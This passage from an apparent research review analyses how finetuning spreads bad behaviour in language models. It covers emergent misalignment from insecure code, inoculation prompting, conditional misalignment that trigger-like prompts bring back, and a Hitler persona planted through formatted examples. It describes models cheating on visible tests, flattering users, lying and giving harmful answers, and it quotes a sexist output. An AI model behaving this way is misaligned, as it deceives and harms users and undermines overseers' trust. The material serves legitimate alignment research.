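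To test this, they finetuned 120 models, teaching each one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or confirming users' wrong answers, under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how *narrow* the learning was by subtracting the behaviour's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Before finetuning, they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured how far this average was from the default prompt's average. Greater distance correlated with narrower learning (mean correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B).

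They then deliberately changed the distance by training a model to respond to web text under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default prompt. Next, they taught it a new behaviour under the playful prompt. When that behaviour was confirming wrong answers, the earlier training reduced the narrowness from 26.0 to 5.6 points, so the habit spread much more widely. The reduction was smaller when the behaviour was mentioning goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

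An instruction to pretend that falsehoods are true would presumably put a model far from its default, so Zhao and colleagues would predict what Slocum's team found. But Zhao's team studied behaviours, and a model might confine a behaviour to one prompt more easily than it could a fact. Their measure of distance would also be high for any two very different prompts, even if both evoked the same character. If unusual prompts make better triggers, a simple trigger could produce the same correlation.

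The one-line warning poses another problem for the persona explanation, because it practically describes a character who writes false documents to deceive models. If Andreas is right that language models infer the author behind a text, training could have changed only the model's persona for this deceiver and left the model's own beliefs unchanged. Evidently that didn't happen for the plausible claims. Either the model did not infer such an author, or inferring one is not enough and the model has to play the role of that author itself.

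A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. One copy of the model would train on chats with the full false account in the system prompt and no instruction to pretend. Another would train on chats with the instruction but not the account. If the first copy did not come to believe the account, then having the account in the prompt would be what prevents the belief. If only the second copy avoided the belief, the persona explanation would be much stronger.

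### Fiction as a frame

Novels contain many false statements that readers don't take as claims about the world. A model that takes a writer's purpose into account should learn what happens in a novel set in an imaginary bakery, but should not learn oven temperatures from it.

In *Believe It or Not*, the "Makebelievistan" label comes closest to testing whether models learn less from fiction, and it did not keep the model from learning plausible claims. But the label was a line above documents that otherwise resembled textbooks and news reports, so it tested the effect of calling text fake more than the effect of writing it as fiction. Enkhbayar's experiment cannot show whether a fictional setting makes a model learn less from a given piece of code, because its fiction contained no insecure code and the same condition included news articles. A clean test would train one copy of a model on short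 stories and another on reference articles, with the same claims stated equally often in both.

Some evidence suggests that models keep implanted claims partly separate from ordinary knowledge. Slocum's team trained probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements in Llama 3.1 8B, then examined what one probe relied on. The probe scored statements as more likely to be false if they activated a feature for hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims a little like thought experiments. However, the researchers caution that a probe could exploit quirks of the training documents, such as an unusually high number of words expressing surprise, even if the model believed the claims.

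Training on invented documents can also make models worse at telling fiction from reality in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional names from the average for 24 real ones. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were new inventions, such as the Ondari River. After ordinary synthetic document finetuning, models lost much of their ability to tell the two apart. The model trained with each document's fact stated in the prompt kept most of it. Its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were no worse, so the difference was specific to telling real things from fictional ones.

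### Whether more capable models would discount more

Larger models are better at recognizing fabricated text, but Slocum's team found no sign that they are better at resisting it. In several families of open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the implanted beliefs were at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable series the team tested, the beliefs were strongest in the largest model. Extra reasoning did not help much either. When Qwen3-32B could reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it seldom abandoned a false claim it had started with.

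The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* gives reasons to expect a change. Its author worries about developers adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AI systems to pretraining data. A model that understood its own situation might recognize these stories as fabrications, learn little from them and come to distrust its developers. The author notes that this kind of pretraining can use 11 billion synthetic tokens, compared with 20 million for each claim in *Believe It or Not*, so the existing experiments may not show what happens at that scale.

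One commenter replies that becoming aware at the end of training would be too late to affect how a model learned from the stories. The model would have to be aware while training on them, or remember them later in enough detail to reconsider them. The author thinks the second is possible, because a model might represent real and synthetic documents differently from the start and use that difference once it has a settled personality. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that such a difference often exists. They identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For the missed claims, the probes detected no consistent difference that a later version of the model could use.

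## Training on bad behaviour with a stated reason for it

Finetuning can change how a model behaves as well as what it believes. In several experiments, researchers trained models on examples of an assistant behaving badly and varied only the reason given for the behaviour. This comes close to changing an author's purpose while keeping the text the same.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

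Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They finetuned models on conversations in which a user asks for ordinary Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

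The standard test has eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Researchers usually sample 100 answers to each, and another model grades how well the answers agree with human values. Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The rates below come from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which reports rates for the original experiment and for its own repetition of the controls.

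| Training data | User asks for | Assistant writes | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Flawed code | 20% (GPT-4o) |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same flawed code | Close to zero |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Sound code | Close to zero |

The assistant's replies are identical in the insecure and educational datasets. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational version is harmless because a reader can explain the assistant's action without assuming it means harm. An assistant that hides a flaw from a trusting user is probably malicious, whereas one that writes the same code for a teacher is being helpful. If training makes a model more like a character who would give the responses it is trained on, as Marks and colleagues propose, the two datasets should have different effects.

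The reason did not stop the model from learning to write flawed code. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the educational version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. The model learned the same skill without the bad character, so it was not simply learning less from the examples overall.

However, a request for flawed code also makes flawed code much easier to predict. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model responded to the assistant's innocent motive or just to a prompt that made the reply easier to predict.

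### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* generalises the educational control. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or explains an unwanted behaviour, finetune the model on the unchanged responses, and then remove the instruction. The model should then show the behaviour less than it would after ordinary finetuning. Two teams developed the method separately, agreed on a name for it, and published papers in October 2025.

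Tan and colleagues first trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

They then trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit loopholes in how a task is graded, and statements of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment for all three datasets. The inoculated models kept the narrow habits from the training data, including writing insecure code, and did about as well as other finetuned models on two knowledge tests.

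In a paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied training data that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. They used small open models and four kinds of data:

| Bad habit in the data | An instruction that worked | One that did not | Effect on the wanted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | Avoid the language C# | More correct programs |
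| Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Such reviews have higher ratings | Reviews about shoe size have higher ratings | Recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreeing with the user's answer to a maths problem | Behave as if the answer is correct | *Respond* as if the answer is correct | Usually a small loss of accuracy |
| Rude replies to posts on Reddit | Write a very mean reply | Write a reply that will trigger a moderation system | Slightly more persuasive replies |

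Every training example in the coding test contained a cheat, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often after finetuning than before. The researchers think the model still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples.

The results on agreeing with users are less impressive, since removing a bad behaviour does not teach the model the good one that should replace it. Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of the maths test, the method rarely led models to correct the user's mistake.

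### What the instruction has to mention

The instruction works best when it describes the behaviour. Tan and colleagues compared four instructions on the insecure-code data. The one about a malicious assistant worked, as did one saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error. An instruction with similar wording but no mention of errors failed, and so did a meaningless string of characters.

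*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same pattern in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts lowered their rate of emergent misalignment from around 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and prompts that elicited the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

The accuracy of the stated reason matters even when the behaviour is conditional. Tan and colleagues made a dataset of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples, with a special marker in the user's message only when the code was insecure. Models trained on it were misaligned when the marker was present. Calling the assistant evil in the training prompt did little to prevent this. Saying that it was evil only when the message contained an unusual token largely prevented it, even though the prompt did not identify the token.

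Wichers and colleagues found that, before finetuning, they could often predict which instructions would work by measuring how strongly each one brought out the bad behaviour in the original model. The correlation between this measure and the instruction's effectiveness was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for rude replies, and 0.57 for both the maths task and the coding task with the model Mixtral.

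The prediction failed for Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat on the coding task before finetuning, yet they still worked as inoculation. The prompts may still have made cheating more likely. Raising the probability of a cheat from one in a million to one in a thousand would rarely produce one in a test, but it would make a cheat in the training data much less surprising to the model.

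### The explaining-away account

These results suggest an explanation that involves how expected a response is. Suppose a prompt *x* leads to a response *y*, and *r* is an added reason. The gain from the reason is

log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x).

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use this gain to explain inoculation in preference training, where a model learns from better and worse answers. They treat the reward for an answer as a sum of terms, one for each property that better answers tend to have, such as being helpful or overconfident. Training raises the log-probability of an answer in proportion to that sum. If a prompt asking for overconfidence already raises the log-probability of overconfident answers by as much as the overconfidence term would, training adds nothing more for overconfidence, but it can still teach the other properties.

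The same idea applies to ordinary finetuning, where the training push on a token's score (its logit) is one minus the token's probability. Suppose a token begins a security flaw and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request, so the push is 0.99. If mentioning a security class in the request raises the probability to 0.5, the gain is log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 5.6 bits, and the push falls to 0.5.

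Halving the first push might not prevent misalignment by itself, but the reason also reduces the total change that training has to make. To bring the token's probability to 0.9, training must raise its log-odds by 6.8 from 0.01 without the reason, but only by 2.2 from 0.5 with it. If that whole increase carried over to requests without the reason, the flaw's probability there would rise from 1% to about 8%, compared with 90% after training without a reason.

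Wichers and colleagues give a similar formula for traits:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces).

Here *k* is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, estimates of *k* were consistently close to 1 across eight traits and four combinations of training data and instruction. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from the model having less to learn, rather than from it confining what it learned to one prompt.

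The formula also predicts that asking for one trait can prevent the model from learning another. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity in the prompt prevented the model from learning brevity but left it nearly as playful. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well. If the instruction brings out more of a trait than the training answers contain, training should reduce the trait. The original theory behind *Inoculation prompting* was that the instruction made bad behaviour consistent with what the user wanted. In a forum comment, a participant in the project wrote that they came to think it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training no longer strengthens a cheating persona.

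### An innocent motive or an expected response

The educational request and the prompt about a malicious assistant both prevented most emergent misalignment, even though they give nearly opposite accounts of the assistant's motive. This suggests that the model did not need an innocent explanation for the flawed code. If it did, calling the assistant evil should have made the misalignment worse.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model perceives malign intent in the training answers and normally shifts its own character to match. A prompt that asks for malice gives the model another explanation for that intent, because the assistant is then evil only on instruction. They apply this account even to the unpopular tastes, which contain nothing harmful. But the prompt might instead have made any strange answer less surprising, and they did not test this possibility separately.

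Other forms of inoculation supply no motive at all:

- **Names.** Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers under that prompt. The name worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, although a matching test with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.
- **Examples.** Wichers and colleagues found that one example of a cheating program was among their best inoculation prompts for code.
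- **Single words.** GPT-4.1 can pick up a liking for owls from lists of numbers written by a model that was told to love them. Prompts about loving owls prevented this, and so did a prompt about hating them. A prompt about loving birds did not.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the inoculation prompt with a small set of extra weights. They trained these weights to produce an unwanted trait, attached them to a model and froze them. They then trained a second set on data containing both the unwanted trait and a wanted one, and discarded the first set. On average over nine tests, this method balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one at least as well as inoculation prompting did, though the uncertainty was wide. It also worked, while inoculation prompts did poorly, in three tests where the models would not or could not show the trait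 when prompted, such as writing in a new cipher.

Expectation therefore explains more of the evidence than motive does. But inferring a purpose may be one way a response becomes expected, because a model has to work out why a security teacher would want flawed code before the word "class" can make such code more likely. To test whether purpose matters beyond that, a researcher would need an innocent reason and a malicious one that raise the probability of the same flawed code equally. None of these studies used prompts matched in this way.

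A prompt can also have an effect merely by being present throughout training. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, because the model learns to associate the trait with the prompt. The same effect can suppress traits that the researchers wanted to keep. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt during training brought back more of the wanted trait, but also more of the unwanted one. Unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in both October 2025 papers, so the mere presence of a prompt probably accounts for only part of the benefit.

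### When the bad behaviour comes back

If a model ties bad behaviour to the training prompt, a similar prompt should bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They repeated the educational experiment with GPT-4.1, and the trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions in a message that mentioned preparing materials for a class and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, for example, the model said in one answer that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, even with the added message.

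This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model understood the assistant's innocent purpose. If it had learned that a helpful assistant writes flawed examples for teachers, mentioning a class should have made it act like that helpful assistant. However, the evidence comes mainly from one model. In GPT-4o, by contrast, only 0.3% of answers to the class prompt were misaligned, so the educational reason seems to have protected that model more fully.

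Inoculation prompts left a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious assistant, then tested it with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The trained model gave misaligned answers to these prompts, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not. The rate of misaligned answers reached 31% across all the prompts tested, including the inoculation prompt itself.

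A more extreme test mixed 90 short answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions that asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no such prompt at test time, seven of them identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of replies, and one showed no benefit from inoculation. When the instruction was present, the rate in the successfully inoculated models was close to 100%. It was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though it varied widely between models. With a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona returned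 only under prompts very close to the original.

Models treat the negation of the instruction as the same explanation, though a reader who understood the instruction as an explanation would not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, the prompts that most strongly brought a behaviour back put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity between internal states predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. The study covers two behaviours and reports only correlations, so it does not establish that the similar state causes the behaviour to return.

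Models also link bad behaviour to cues that give no reason for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another test, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answer as Python code. Even the original insecure-code model, which had no inoculation, gave more misaligned answers in a coding context, 65% compared with 20%. A stated reason may therefore act partly as fish did in the recipes, as a feature that distinguishes the bad examples from the rest.

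Better training data can make the cue more precise. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) put the inoculation prompt only on examples that contained the unwanted trait, and added clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculation prompt. This narrowed the range of prompts that brought the trait back. The clean examples showed the model that "never adopt" should lead to different behaviour from "adopt", which the training data in ordinary inoculation does not show.

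A cue can also selectively affect what a model learns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a model on risky advice enclosed in a special marker whose meaning the model had already learned. Some versions of the advice were in German or Shakespearean English. The model used these styles elsewhere, so the marker had not made it ignore the text, but it carried over less of the misalignment. Ordinary inoculation prompting still suppressed misalignment better than the marker did.

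### Training on the model's own answers

In most of these experiments, another model or a person wrote the bad responses. The model being trained may assign these responses a low probability even when it is instructed to give them. If the behaviour spreads because of this low probability, a model should learn less misalignment from bad responses that it wrote itself under the same instruction.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and be truthful about everything else, then finetuned it on its own answers with the instruction still in the prompt. Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own output would barely change it, so they discarded every response containing a word that began with "a". For comparison, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that Qwen3-32B had written under the same instruction.

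When the instruction was present at test time, the model trained on its own responses gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's responses. A harmless variant of the instruction and one with the opposite meaning no longer caused any misalignment in the model trained on its own responses. The original instruction concerned only trivia, so that model was not simply obeying it when it gave the remaining misaligned answers.

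Among other models, training on its own responses substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across five sets of responses ranging from typical to untypical of the model being trained, conditional misalignment rose as the responses became less probable under that model. This supports the explaining-away account more directly than the comparison between GPT-4.1's and Qwen's responses, which also differ in style.

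Another test put a reason inside the response. Qwen3-32B wrote reasoning before each false answer, for instance that the user wanted an incorrect one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on these responses. The table shows how often DeepSeek gave misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt was present.

| Training responses from Qwen3-32B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
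| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues regard the reasoning as an extended form of inoculation, because it puts the false answer in a harmless context. But most of the improvement occurred even with the reasoning removed. Those responses still contained empty tags, and answers written after reasoning may also differ in other ways. Only the fall from 6.3% to 3.1% can be credited to the stated reasons.

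Training on the model's own responses matters in practice because companies commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in this setting. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed in its risk reports that it used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against models learning to cheat during reinforcement learning.

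### Deliberate lies and sincere errors

An experimenter can also vary the purpose behind a response and then hide it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, did this with false but harmless answers. They had a model write the answers under various instructions, then finetuned the model on the questions and answers without the instructions, so any effect of the author's purpose had to come through the answers.

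In the first experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was trained on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In all four subjects, the model gave more misaligned answers after training on answers that were more wrong. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

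The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to state answers it still represents as false, and that this inconsistency leads to broader misalignment. We would expect much the same pattern if the model were making inferences about the author. An author who places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid might be mistaken, but one of the worst answers had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico, and someone who writes that is surely not trying to inform anyone.

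The second experiment compared two sets of answers that gave the same false outcome, one written in effect by a liar and the other by a sincere but mistaken author. It used 12 facts that the model already believed, including that Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016. For the *instructed-false* answers, the researchers told the writing model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the *immersive-false* answers, they described a world in which Remain had won and told the writing model that it knew this to be true.

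Training on the liar's answers caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on the standard questions, and for 11 of them on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute. The gap was large for some facts and almost zero for others.

Linear probes showed that the models trained on the instructed-false answers also kept more of their belief in the true outcome. Most of the models trained on the immersive-false answers represented the false outcome as true. When the researchers left out one exception, a fact about Pluto, remaining belief in the true outcome correlated strongly with misalignment on the standard questions, at 0.96 for the instructed-false answers and 0.80 for the immersive-false ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the immersive-false answers gave the model a coherent story to believe, while the instructed-false answers taught it to assert what it did not believe.

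That explanation does not require the model to have detected who was lying, and there is only slight evidence that it did. For seven of the facts, the researchers measured how strongly the training answers activated directions for dishonesty and other traits in the model before finetuning. The liar's answers scored higher for dishonesty, but the difference was clear for only four of the seven. A classifier that counted words could tell the two sets of answers apart 89% of the time. Its accuracy was only 60% on a fact it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact. The answers may also have differed in how much supporting detail they gave for the false outcome, which could affect belief regardless of the author's purpose.

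The comparison changes if the instruction to lie stays in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues kept it there in their trivia experiments, and the trained models behaved well on ordinary questions, with misalignment returning mainly when the instruction was given. *Believe It or Not* found that keeping an instruction to pretend in the prompt prevented a model from coming to believe false claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test whether keeping their own instructions in the prompt would have removed the difference between the liar's answers and the sincere author's.
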